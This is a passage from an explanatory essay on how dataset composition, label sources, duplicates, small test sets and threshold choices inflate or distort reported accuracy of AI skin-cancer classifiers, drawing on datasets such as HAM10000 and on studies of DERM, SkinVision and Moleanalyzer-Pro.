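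Any overall score depends mostly on moles. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis, 2026) reports 93% accuracy on 2,014 of the images, but a program that called every image a mole would have been right 68% of the time. Specificity depends on moles even more, because they make up 83% of the 8,061 benign images (excluding the group that includes Bowen's disease, an early cancer).

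Pathology confirmed 53.3% of the images in the set, although researchers sometimes describe the whole set as confirmed, as *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* does. The share is lower for moles. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) used every biopsy-verified image of a melanoma or mole in the set, 3,611 in all. Subtracting the melanomas leaves about 2,500 moles, or 37% of all the moles in the set. The other 4,200 or so make up just over half of all the benign images.

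Most of them come from a programme in Vienna that photographs high-risk patients' moles every 6 to 12 months. It supplied 3,720 mole images, and pathology confirmed only about 20 of them. Tschandl and colleagues accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. For typical benign lesions without a biopsy or follow-up, they required two experts to independently reach the same unequivocal diagnosis. Other sets have used looser rules. For ISIC's 2020 competition set, six months without malignant change was enough, according to *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (2020). This gives a slow-growing melanoma less time to change visibly.

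Both HAM10000 rules select for easy examples. Dermatologists remove a mole if it worries them enough at the first visit or changes suspiciously later. The moles still in the programme after 18 months have therefore passed several visual inspections, and a classifier works from much the same visual evidence. The requirement for an unequivocal diagnosis excludes doubtful lesions. Even among the biopsied lesions, the researchers dropped cases in which the pathologist favoured a mole but could not rule out an early melanoma.

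Dermatologists in Vienna mostly monitor atypical moles and add a few unremarkable ones chosen at random. As a group, these moles are probably harder to classify than a random sample of the public's moles and easier than the moles that doctors removed.

The unbiopsied moles in HAM10000 could raise a system's measured specificity. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95% of these moles as benign, but 70% of the other benign lesions. Its specificity would be 83% on the full set but 70% without these moles.

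The Vienna programme's images could also raise scores for a reason unrelated to look-alikes. All 3,954 come from a single camera system, and only 26 show a melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. A classifier trained on part of HAM10000 could learn to recognise images from that system and label them benign.

PH2, an older set of 40 melanomas and 160 moles, has pathology results for even fewer of its moles. Tschandl and colleagues list pathology for 20.5% of its images, which amounts to all the melanomas and one mole.

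### Unremarkable lesions and suspicious ones

The ISIC 2024 set consists almost entirely of unremarkable lesions, by design. Kurtansky and colleagues note that dermatologists normally use dermoscopy to record the more atypical lesions, so collections of dermoscopic images tend to under-represent ordinary ones. They instead used whole-body photographs of 1,042 patients at seven centres. Software cropped out every lesion it detected that was wider than 2.5 mm, along with any smaller one a clinician had marked.

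The resulting set contains 400,552 benign lesions and 393 cancers, about 1,000 to one. Only 561 of the benign lesions have a specific diagnosis. The other 399,991 are labeled only "benign", because a dermatologist examined the patient's skin and found nothing concerning about them.

This set is well suited to testing software that scans a patient's whole skin. It contains an average of 384 benign lesions per patient, so even a system with 99% specificity would raise nearly four false alarms per patient. The set is a poor guide to performance on the lesions that lead to biopsies, because a system could raise a false alarm on all 561 benign lesions with a specific diagnosis and lose only 0.14 percentage points of specificity. The set has nonetheless been influential. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* reports that the competition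 drew more than 13,000 entrants.

Such labels can also hide missed cancers. If the dermatologists had overlooked a cancer in one of every 2,000 lesions labelled only "benign", the set would contain about 200 unrecognised cancers, half the number of confirmed ones. Specificity would barely change, but measured sensitivity would probably be too high because the calculation would leave out these harmless-looking cancers.

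MILK10k contains 5,240 lesions that doctors suspected of being malignant, 5,016 of which they had biopsied or removed. Unlike HAM10000, it also includes inflammatory and infectious conditions. The images therefore suit tests of software that gives dermatologists a second opinion before a biopsy. ISIC Archive's *MILK10k Benchmark* provides a separate test set covering the same 11 diagnostic groups. *PRISM*, which presents a classifier evaluated on MILK10k, reports fewer than ten examples in some groups.

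BCN20000 also over-represents difficult lesions, because the hospital receives challenging cases from other centres in its region. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019) wrote in *BCN20000*, an early description of the set, that most images would be considered hard to diagnose and that doctors had to remove the lesions. But about half the training images show cancers, all of which were biopsied, so the statement does not establish that doctors biopsied most of the moles. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues discarded images when reviewers did not agree unanimously on the diagnosis, which may have removed some of the hardest. The test images include 395 of scars and 375 of inflammatory lesions, and the training images include neither.

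For PAD-UFES-20, the negative class depends on which images researchers keep. *Improving the Classification Effect of Clinical Images of Diseases* (2024) reports that all the cancers were biopsied and that dermatologists jointly diagnosed everything else. But Raumanns and colleagues kept only lesions with a biopsy result and a recorded sex, and still had 346 benign lesions (29%) alongside 833 cancers. They counted actinic keratoses as benign, although HAM10000 groups these with an early cancer. Mexia Diaz and colleagues used the images with a skin-tone label and had 122 benign lesions (10%) and 1,090 cancers. Both studies named PAD-UFES-20 as their test set.

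### Duplicates and label errors

Repeated images and images labelled with the wrong diagnosis can distort a score whatever the mix of lesions. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) looked for such problems in six image sets, including PAD-UFES-20 and PH2, with 10,965 images in total. Software produced ranked lists of the images most likely to be irrelevant, repeated or wrongly labelled, and three experts reviewed each list from the top until they had seen 58 items in a row without a problem.

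They counted only problems on which all three agreed, and found 56 pairs of near duplicates in PAD-UFES-20 and 156 in SD-128, a set of 5,619 photographs. Rates in every set were at most 2.8% for near duplicates, 1.8% for irrelevant images and 1.2% for label errors. They found no problems in PH2.

Gröger and colleagues then tested two existing classifiers before and after removing the irrelevant and repeated images. AUC changed most for one classifier on DDI, a set of 656 photographs, where it fell by 1.0 percentage point. No other change exceeded 0.3 points. Both classifiers were trained on other image collections, so the experiment does not measure how much performance improves when the training data include images of a test lesion.

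The researchers estimated the number of label errors but did not correct them, partly because some of the diagnoses came from pathology. An expert who rejects a pathologist's diagnosis on the basis of a photograph may be looking at an unusual lesion. In DDI, at least two of the three experts judged 43 labels wrong, but all three agreed on only eight. Removing every lesion whose appearance did not match its biopsy result would remove many of the look-alikes and make the test easier.

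Abhishek and colleagues found that 641 lesions appeared in both the training and test sets of DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 with the images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. HAM10000 has several photographs of some lesions, so its 10,015 images show only 7,470 distinct ones, and DermaMNIST's split did not keep photographs of the same lesion together. The researchers also found 18 pairs of images in HAM10000 itself that showed the same lesion under two different identity numbers.

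Scores rose after the overlap was fixed, although they should have fallen. One standard network had an AUC of 0.917 and an accuracy of 73.5% on the original DermaMNIST, and 0.946 and 82.5% on the corrected version. The correction had moved all images of shared lesions into the training set, which gave the network more images to learn from. This move may also have made the test easier. Tschandl and colleagues kept only one image of each mole from the Vienna follow-up programme, while another Vienna collection, with far more biopsies, included lesions photographed three times. Moving repeatedly photographed lesions out of the test set would therefore have left it with a higher share of unbiopsied moles, even if the overall share of moles stayed about the same.

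Abhishek and colleagues also trained the network on the HAM10000 images and tested it on the 1,511 separate images from ISIC's 2018 competition. Its AUC was 0.892 and its accuracy was 67.6%. The two sets had similar proportions of each diagnosis, so those proportions are unlikely to explain the drop. Harder examples within each diagnosis or differences in how the images were taken could explain it.

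When two dermatologists assessed 504 images from Fitzpatrick17k, only 69% clearly showed the stated disease, and 3.4% had the wrong label. In an audit, researchers used software to compare all the images, then manually checked the 1,425 most similar pairs and found that 1,402 were true duplicates. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images were labeled with different diagnoses. The set also included pictures of plants, animals and microscope slides. The cleaned version has 11,394 images, 31% fewer than the original.

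The effect of this cleaning on scores is unclear. On a random test sample, accuracy across the 114 conditions was 24% after cleaning, compared with the 20% the set's creators reported. On a small group of images a dermatologist had verified, accuracy was 5% after cleaning, compared with the creators' 27%. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly because the two studies divided the images differently. The creators also used the same images to choose the best version of their network and to report its final accuracy, which tends to inflate the score.

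### Training and testing on different labels

In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) tested how much the source of a diagnosis matters when the images stay the same. They took 402 melanomas and 402 moles from HAM10000 and the ISIC archive, all biopsied, and labelled each image twice, once with the biopsy result and once with the majority verdict of dermatologists at nine German university hospitals. An average of 21 dermatologists judged each image, and the majority recognised 65% of the melanomas and 66% of the moles.

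The researchers trained the same type of network on each set of labels and scored each network against both sets, using 384 of the images for testing. They never tested a network on lesions it had trained on, and they repeated the procedure ten times. The table gives the average accuracy.

| | Scored against dermatologists' verdicts | Scored against biopsy results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dermatologists' verdicts | 75.0% | 64.2% |
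| Trained on biopsy results | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A network trained on the dermatologists' verdicts appeared to be right 75% of the time when those verdicts also served as the answers, but it was right only 64% of the time when judged against biopsies. By the latter standard, its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 59%, close to the dermatologists' own 72% and 59% on the same images. The network had probably learned the dermatologists' mistakes along with their skill, and a test that used their verdicts as answers counted those mistakes as correct.

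The same thing could happen with the unbiopsied moles in HAM10000, but the effect is likely to be much smaller than 11 points. In the experiment, the dermatologists' verdicts were wrong for about a third of the images. Hekler and colleagues attributed this low accuracy to the choice of lesions, all of which someone had thought worth a biopsy, and expected it to rise if the test included simpler cases. Verdicts would be wrong far less often for moles that had stayed unchanged through 18 months of follow-up. The experiment also used only one type of network and a small number of images.

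## What systematic reviews find about small and non-independent test sets

A small test set can give a misleading score even if its mix of lesions is realistic and its diagnoses are reliable. Systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets stated criteria, have found many tests of skin-cancer systems that used fewer than 200 lesions. They have also found studies that tested a system partly on the images used to build it.

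### Chance and the choice of the best result

Suppose a system finds 18 of the 20 melanomas in a test set. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 70% to 97%. If it had found 180 of 200, the interval would be 85% to 93%.

A large test set can still give very little information about look-alikes, because the same arithmetic applies to each kind of benign lesion. A test might contain 400 benign lesions but only 12 irritated seborrhoeic keratoses. If the system correctly classifies nine of the 12 as benign, its true specificity for irritated keratoses could be from about 47% to 91%.

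On a small test set, chance raises scores about as often as it lowers them. If a system's true sensitivity is 80%, about 21% of tests with 20 melanomas would give a result of 90% or more, and about 20% would give 70% or less. Reporting only the best of several results biases scores upward. If a team tries ten models on the same 20 melanomas, each with a true sensitivity of 80% and making unrelated mistakes, there is a 90% chance that the best will catch at least 18. With 200 melanomas, the chance that any of the ten reaches 90% is well below 1%. Real models often miss the same lesions, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

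Choosing the threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect. A team whose system missed two of 20 melanomas can lower the threshold to include both and report a sensitivity of 100%. The next 20 melanomas may well include some that score below the new threshold. If journals publish high results more readily than low ones, the published average will be too high even if every team reported its figures honestly.

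### Lower sensitivity in independent tests

In *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma* (2019), Dick, Sinz and colleagues combined 70 studies published by the end of 2018, many of which tested systems much simpler than today's neural networks. Pooled sensitivity was 51% (95% interval 34% to 69%) in studies that used an independent test set, kept apart from the images used to develop the system, and 82% in studies that did not. Specificity was similar, at 83% and 85% respectively.

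Overfitting is a more likely explanation for this pattern than look-alikes alone, since at a fixed threshold look-alikes affect only specificity. An overfitted program has learned accidental details of its training images that don't help with new ones. The loss may have been mostly in sensitivity because training sets often contain fewer melanomas than moles. The independent sets may also have contained melanomas that were harder to recognize.

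Look-alikes could still have contributed if developers raised the threshold to classify more of the difficult moles as benign and so missed more melanomas. The meta-analysis cannot separate these explanations, because it compares different systems in different studies.

*Automated detection of nonmelanoma skin cancer using digital images* (Marka, Carter and colleagues, 2019), a review, lists three studies by the same lead researcher that used the same type of program to look for the blood vessels of basal cell carcinoma. Each study had about 300 carcinomas and 360 benign lesions. The AUC was 0.90 and 0.97 in the two studies that tested the program on its own training images, and 0.83 in the study that repeatedly set aside a tenth of the images for testing. The programs were not identical, so the overlap between training and test images may not explain the whole difference.

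### Test sizes and the choice of lesions

Marka and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and reported that test sets ranged from ten to 710 lesions. These figures are not comparable, because the ten lesions include moles, while the 710 are only the cancers in a test set that also had about 2,000 other lesions.

In the ten-lesion test, a program separated basal cell carcinomas from moles without error, but a perfect score on ten lesions is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%. The test also contained no seborrhoeic keratoses, scars or inflamed skin. Small test sets cannot explain every perfect score, however, because a later study by the same lead researcher reported 100% sensitivity and specificity on 1,200 images, 300 of them showing seborrhoeic keratoses.

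In 29 of the 39 studies, the researchers did not use a consecutive series, which would include every suspicious lesion seen at a clinic over some period. Their choices of benign lesions varied widely. Three studies used only actinic keratoses, and one used eczema and impetigo. Six did not specify the benign lesions, so their specificity is almost impossible to interpret. Four studies made the cancers easier to detect by including only carcinomas with the visible feature that the program looked for, such as an ulcer.

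One of the consecutive series, with 78 basal and squamous cell carcinomas among 877 lesions, gave a very different result. The program detected all the carcinomas but had a specificity of only 12%. A cautious threshold may have contributed as much to the low specificity as difficult benign lesions did.

Marka and colleagues also introduced some selection of their own by recording only the model with the best result when a study had tested several, as eight of the 39 studies had.

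*Comparative Analysis of Diagnostic Techniques for Melanoma Detection* (Blundo, Cignoni and colleagues, 2021), a review of more specialised devices, found even smaller collections, with a median of 137 samples across 19 studies that used automatic classification. These studies analysed measurements such as reflected light spectra, electrical resistance and heat, so the figure does not describe research on ordinary photographs. It also appears to cover whole data sets, including the training data, so the test sets were often smaller. Some teams chose their threshold after the test, and two reused some of their training data for testing.

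In one study that Blundo and colleagues cite, an electrical device had a sensitivity of 100%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 100%. An interval that wide implies that the study included only one melanoma. Their review also pooled three studies of light spectroscopy and reported a sensitivity of 93.0%, with an interval from 92.8% to 93.2%, even though the three studies had wide intervals. An interval that narrow would normally require about 60,000 melanomas.

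*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) covers nine studies of phone apps, with 15 to 199 lesions each. After exclusions, the median was 108. In eight of the nine, the lesions did not represent those app users would photograph. One study left out moles with marked atypia and other hard-to-diagnose lesions, and another dropped lesions when repeated photographs received conflicting ratings. The apps failed to give a result for up to 45% of lesions, and most studies left these failures out of their accuracy figures.

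Freeman and colleagues conclude that the apps would probably be less accurate in everyday use. This is a reasonable inference from the studies that excluded look-alikes or unusable photographs. It is less certain for specificity in the studies of lesions that doctors had already chosen to remove, because the public would photograph many more plainly harmless spots, which could raise specificity. Blurred pictures and conditions that an app had not been trained on could still cancel out that gain.

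The largest of these reviews, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms for early detection of skin cancer* (Jones, Matin and colleagues, 2022), excluded studies below a minimum size and covered 272 studies published between 2000 and August 2021. For 28% of the studies, the reviewers could not tell which types of lesion were included. 23% did not fully describe their training and test sets, and in 18% the two sets were not independent or not clearly so. Only two studies had data from people without a doctor's referral, and one of those used survey answers instead of images.

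More than half of the 272 studies used images from the ISIC archive. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may distort their averages. Reusing the same images also creates a field-wide version of the problem with choosing the best of ten models. If many teams try many designs on the same public images, some published designs will suit those images partly by luck.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

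All the studies that Marka and colleagues reviewed were computer tests on stored images. Reviewers can now draw on more prospective studies, in which researchers assess lesions as patients come to a clinic. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2026) found 11 such studies, five of which gave results for AI alone. The median number of melanomas per study was 59. With 59 melanomas, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a confidence interval from about 80% to 95%, which is narrower than with 20 melanomas but still wide.

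Nine of the 11 studies included only suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions. The reviewers conclude that this probably overstated sensitivity and understated specificity for routine practice. Their pooled figures for AI, 81% sensitivity and 76% specificity, are simple averages of ten results, so a result from 18 melanomas has the same weight as one from 140. Four of the ten results come from one study, which tested two versions of one product at two clinics.

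Dermatologists' pooled specificity was 75%, compared with 91% in a 2008 review of studies from 1993 to 2006. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that earlier studies contained more obvious melanomas and simpler benign lesions. This is plausible, but their references give it little support, because only one of the eight studies they cite dates from 1993 to 2006 and three appeared in 2022 or later.

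Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026) analysed many of the same studies in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*. Their pooled sensitivity for AI was 76%, with an interval from 43% to 93%, based on only six results. When they kept one result per study, the estimate rose to 85.5%.

They also found a perfect correlation between the systems' sensitivity and their false alarm rates, and concluded that the systems differed almost entirely in their thresholds and not in their underlying ability. Six results are too few to support that conclusion, especially as four come from two studies that each tested a pair of programs. In one pair, the program that caught more melanomas (88% compared with 83%) also correctly identified more benign lesions (79% compared with 75%). Changing the threshold cannot improve both figures, though with only 59 melanomas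 the difference may be due to chance.

The two reviews give different sensitivities for dermatologists who used AI in one study of 38 melanomas. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report 91.9% and Diao and colleagues report 100%, a difference of three melanomas. The overall accuracy that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report, 86.4%, is only possible if the dermatologists caught all 38.

Ivanovic and colleagues report a pooled AUC of 0.92 from nine test sets, but these include photographs of nail fungus and microscope slides of tissue, so the figure is not an estimate for photographs of skin lesions. For one study with 21 melanomas, they used the sensitivity at the threshold that gave the best combined result in that study, which tends to make the sensitivity too high.

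More teams now test their systems on new patients, but the number of cancers is often still small, and reviewers still criticise the choice of lesions. Testing on outside data is also far from routine in other kinds of medical imaging. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) describes a search in which 318 papers were screened and 211 were rejected because they had no external validation.

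### How reviewers rate the choice of lesions

Most of these reviewers used QUADAS-2, a tool that Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues published in 2011 for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers four areas: how researchers selected patients, how they ran the test, how they established the true diagnosis, and whether they included everyone in the analysis. For each area, reviewers rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. For the first three, they also rate applicability, which is how well the study matches the review's question.

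The patient-selection questions are the most relevant to look-alikes. Reviewers ask whether the researchers took a consecutive or random sample, avoided recruiting cancer cases and controls separately, and avoided inappropriate exclusions, such as leaving out patients who were hard to diagnose. Marka and colleagues rated the 2017 study by Esteva and colleagues at high risk of bias in patient selection.

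Reviewers can reach opposite ratings for the same design. Marka and colleagues gave their best ratings to studies of consecutive lesions that doctors had found suspicious. Blundo and colleagues rated a study at high risk of bias if it included only preselected patients or highly suspicious lesions, and Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues also treated such preselection as a source of bias. The right sample depends on how the software will be used. A "high risk" rating therefore does not show whether a study's specificity is too high or too low.

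QUADAS-2 ratings also do not account for a study's size. Vali, Lee and colleagues, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), examined 11 studies of a test for liver scarring and found that the proportions at low and high risk of bias changed when they weighted each study by its number of patients. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2026) points out that QUADAS-2 also does not fully cover overfitting or overlap between training and test data. Newer tools fill some of these gaps. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* (2026), QUADAS-AI covers the choice of threshold and external validation, and PROBAST-AI covers overfitting and sample size.

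Reviewers can only judge what authors report, and two checklists list what authors should include. STARD 2015 is a general checklist for diagnostic studies. Its items include the distribution of alternative diagnoses among people without the target disease, which for skin cancer means a count of each benign condition. Other items cover how the authors chose the sample size and whether they set the threshold in advance. STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD 2015 with items on the data sets and how the authors evaluated the system.

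CLEAR Derm (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2022), which is specific to dermatology, recommends reporting the number of images in the training and test sets, the balance of diagnoses, the labelling method, and how the system handles images unlike those it was trained on. Authors who follow both checklists should give a count for each benign diagnosis, but they could still list 200 seborrhoeic keratoses without stating how many had looked like cancer to a doctor.

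## The same model tested on easy and on difficult benign lesions

The most direct evidence on look-alikes comes from studies that report separate results for benign lesions that worried a doctor and those that did not. When two papers test different systems on different images, a gap between their scores could come from the software, the cameras or the choice of threshold. Testing one model on both kinds of lesion in the same study rules out most of these explanations.

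### Suspicious lesions and control lesions

In 2017 and 2018, seven UK hospitals tested DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a neural-network system for detecting melanoma in dermoscopic images. *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma* (Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes 514 patients who each had at least one suspicious pigmented lesion due for biopsy. The hospitals photographed these lesions and control lesions from the same patients with two phones and a digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) camera. The image set contained 551 biopsied lesions, 125 of them melanomas, and 999 controls.

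For each camera, the researchers calculated DERM's AUC on the biopsied lesions alone and then on all lesions. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Camera | Biopsied lesions only | All lesions, including controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6s | 0.901 (0.863–0.940) | 0.958 (0.941–0.976) | 0.057 |
| Galaxy S6 | 0.858 (0.810–0.907) | 0.938 (0.914–0.962) | 0.080 |
| DSLR | 0.869 (0.808–0.930) | 0.918 (0.875–0.961) | 0.049 |

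Adding the controls raised the AUC on every camera, although the software and the melanomas stayed the same. Changing the camera made less difference. On the biopsied lesions, the AUCs for the best and worst cameras differed by 0.043.

The contrast between biopsied benign lesions and controls is larger than the table shows, because both columns include the biopsied lesions. Controls made up 999 (70%) of the 1,425 benign lesions that the hospitals collected. If the analysed images had the same proportions, DERM's AUC against the controls alone, calculated with the weighted-average formula, would be about 0.98 on the iPhone, 0.97 on the Galaxy and 0.94 on the DSLR. In the iPhone images, DERM would then score a biopsied benign lesion above a melanoma in about 10% of pairs, but a control above a melanoma in only about 2%.

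The proportion of controls may have been different, because many images were not analysed. The researchers used 286 to train DERM, another 849 were missing or unsuitable, and only 77 of the 125 melanomas entered the primary analysis. But whatever the proportion, the iPhone AUC against the controls must lie between 0.958 and 1, since adding them raised the average from 0.901 to 0.958. The missing images are a bigger concern for the absolute figures. If the unusable photographs mostly showed awkward lesions, the figures in both columns could be too high. Training on images from the trial may also have raised these figures, because DERM had already learned from the same hospitals' photographs.

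Uncertain labels are unlikely to explain the difference. The control lesions had no biopsy, so a few could have been unrecognised melanomas. DERM would probably have scored some of these highly, and those scores would have counted as errors and lowered the AUC for all lesions. Differences between patients are also unlikely to explain the difference in AUC, because the control lesions came from the same people as the suspicious ones.

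An AUC does not show how many harmless lesions a system would flag in use. In *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer Screening*, Sangers and colleagues (2022) report specificity separately for suspicious lesions and benign controls. They tested SkinVision, a consumer phone app that rates a photographed lesion as low or high risk, on 418 suspicious lesions and 367 benign controls from 372 patients in the Netherlands between January and August 2020. The patients' median age was 71.

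The app assessed each lesion after the clinical diagnosis but before any pathology result. The final diagnosis came from pathology where available and otherwise from a dermatologist's clinical diagnosis. The app was meant to detect premalignant lesions as well as cancers. So flagging an actinic keratosis would count as a success here, although it would be a false alarm in a study that treats the condition as benign.

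The app had a sensitivity of 86.9% and an overall specificity of 70.4%. It cleared 80.1% of the control lesions but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that turned out to be benign.

These three specificities reveal the mix of benign lesions. If w is the share that were controls, then:

w × 80.1 + (1 − w) × 45.5 = 70.4

This gives w = 24.9 ÷ 34.6, or about 72%. With 367 controls, the study must have had about 510 benign lesions, about 143 of them suspicious. The other 275 or so suspicious lesions were malignant or premalignant. By these estimates, the app raised about 73 false alarms on controls and 78 on benign suspicious lesions. Benign suspicious lesions made up 28% of all benign lesions but more than half of the false alarms.

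The same two group results give the overall specificity for any other mix.

| Controls as a share of benign lesions | Overall specificity | False alarms per 1,000 benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78% | 216 |
| 72% (the study's own mix) | 70% | 296 |
| 50% | 63% | 372 |
| 20% | 52% | 476 |
| 0% | 46% | 545 |

The last row applies to second opinions before a biopsy. The first row is only a rough guide to everyday use, because app users choose spots that worry them, which may differ from those that would worry a dermatologist, and many are much younger than 71.

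The app's all-clears were also unreliable for suspicious lesions. It would have cleared about 65 of the benign ones and 36 of the malignant or premalignant ones, so more than a third of its all-clears in this group would have been wrong. That share is high partly because about two thirds of the suspicious lesions were malignant or premalignant, and it would be lower in a clinic with fewer cancers.

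The 45.5% specificity for suspicious benign lesions is based on only about 143 lesions, with a confidence interval from about 38% to 54%. Even the upper end is far below the 80.1% for controls. Specificity was also lower in skin folds (56.6%) than on smooth skin (72.0%), and suspicious lesions may have been more common in the folds. But location alone can't explain the gap between suspicious and control lesions, because both figures would then lie between 56.6% and 72.0%, and neither does. Sensitivity also differed by phone, at 91.0% on iPhones and 83.0% on Android phones.

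The people who choose the product have not always seen the separate results. SkinVision's web page *For Healthcare Professionals* says the study included 785 lesions and found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 80.1%, but that specificity applies only to the 367 controls. A later study of the same app, *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, cites a specificity of 70–78% from earlier validation work and gives no separate figure for suspicious lesions. A doctor who relied on either source would not learn that the app flagged more than half of the benign lesions that already looked suspicious. SkinVision funded the 2022 study but had no part in its design, analysis or writing.

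### A network that did well on combined moles

The UK and Dutch studies both defined difficult lesions by a doctor's suspicion, but those lesions may not be difficult for a neural network. Combined moles are a useful test because doctors know them as melanoma look-alikes. Researchers tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a neural network approved for sale in Europe, on dermoscopic images of 36 combined moles and 36 melanomas. It flagged 97.1% of the melanomas and classified 78.8% of the moles as benign. Eleven dermatologists averaged 90.6% and 71.0% on the same task, though neither difference was statistically significant.

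Moleanalyzer-Pro's specificity of 78.8% on a known look-alike is much better than SkinVision's 45.5% on suspicious benign lesions, but the two results are only loosely comparable. Moleanalyzer-Pro was tested on dermoscopic images of a single type of mole, and SkinVision on phone photographs of lesions that had worried a doctor. A better comparison is with Moleanalyzer-Pro's own results on a broader mix of lesions. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2020) tested it against an older image analyser, which relied on hand-designed features, using 1,981 lesions from real-world practice. The older program had a specificity of 86.6%, and Moleanalyzer-Pro's was significantly higher.

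The network's specificity was therefore at least eight points lower on combined moles than on the broader set. One would expect a drop on look-alikes, but the evidence for it is weak. With so few moles, the confidence interval for the 78.8% runs from 62.8% to 89.1%, so the true drop could be large or very small.

The melanomas may have made the task easier, since their average depth of 1.3 mm suggests that the set included some well-developed tumours. Sensitivity could be lower in a test of combined moles against very early melanomas. The set also contained no keratoses or other benign growths, so the result does not extend to those look-alikes.

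The researchers also calculated what would happen if dermatologists used the network to check their melanoma diagnoses and dropped any that it classified as benign. The dermatologists' specificity would rise from 71.0% to 90.3%, and their sensitivity would hardly change. If the network and the dermatologists had made their errors on the same moles, specificity would have risen only to roughly 79%. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have reached about 94%. The calculated 90.3% is closer to 94%, so the network correctly classified many of the moles that the dermatologists misdiagnosed, and misclassified some that they recognised as benign.

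A test set built from lesions that doctors found suspicious is therefore somewhat harder for doctors than for software. It contains the moles that misled a doctor, but it may lack the moles most likely to mislead the software, because no one thought to remove them.

### Benign lesions on the hands and feet of Black patients

A network can also misclassify nearly all the benign lesions in a group. Mitre, Hosein and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, studied benign pigmented lesions on the hands and feet of Black patients at several centres. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, the study covered 249 lesions in 100 patients and tested the winning network from ISIC's 2020 competition. At a threshold meant to give 95% sensitivity, the network classified as benign 4.3% of the lesions on palms and soles, 1.4% of those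 on the backs of the hands and feet, and none of those on the nails.

For comparison, Ivanovic and colleagues cite a specificity of 37.4% in a mostly White group of patients. This figure comes from the PROVE-AI study, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, which applied a 95% sensitivity threshold to biopsied lesions and measured a sensitivity of 96.8%. The specificity was low because the benign lesions had looked suspicious enough to biopsy. The lesions Mitre and colleagues studied were much harder still for the network.

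A study of benign lesions cannot measure how many melanomas the network detects. But even if it detected 95% of melanomas on the palms and soles of Black patients, it would also flag about 96% of the benign lesions there, so melanoma would be no more likely after a positive result than before the test.

Part of the failure may occur because some benign lesions resemble melanoma. In a Japanese population, pigment along the skin ridges of the palms and soles had a specificity of 99.0% for melanoma. *Plantar Hyperpigmentation* (*Cutis*, 2024) shows the same pattern on the sole of a 62-year-old man of African descent whose dark patches were harmless. According to the article, the Japanese figure does not apply reliably to Black people, partly because of this natural darkening. A network that had learned to associate the ridge pattern with melanoma would flag many harmless patches.

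But the ridge pattern cannot explain the even lower specificity on the backs of the hands and feet, where the skin lacks those ridges. A more likely cause there is that the network was unfamiliar with such images. Ivanovic and colleagues note that the ISIC images come disproportionately from lighter-skinned people in Europe and Australia, with very few from people with the darkest skin. The network may have treated dark surrounding skin, or an unfamiliar part of the body, as a sign of cancer.

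The comparison with PROVE-AI cannot separate these causes, because the patients' skin colour and the location of the lesions changed together. Researchers would need to run the same network on palm and sole lesions in White patients, and on trunk lesions in Black patients. Location would be the main problem if specificity fell sharply only in the first group, and skin colour would be if it fell sharply only in the second.

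Some services exclude these lesions. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a study of DERM at a hospital in the North West of England, lists palms and soles among the sites DERM does not assess. DERM also excludes ulcerated lesions, lesions wider than 2.3 cm and those obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. These exclusions may protect patients from unreliable results, but they also change the case mix, so accuracy figures from such a service apply only to the lesions it accepts.

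### Matching the mix of conditions

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, deliberately changed the mix of conditions and measured the effect. Their model, from Google, uses up to six photographs and 25 items of medical information about a patient to rank 419 possible skin conditions. It was trained on 41,290 cases.

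The test used 2,500 cases that 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area had sent to Stanford dermatologists for remote advice. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,681 cases with photographs taken by clinic staff and 569 with photographs taken by patients. They measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis. A panel of three dermatologists determined the correct diagnosis from the photographs and medical history, so the score measures agreement with dermatologists, not with biopsies.

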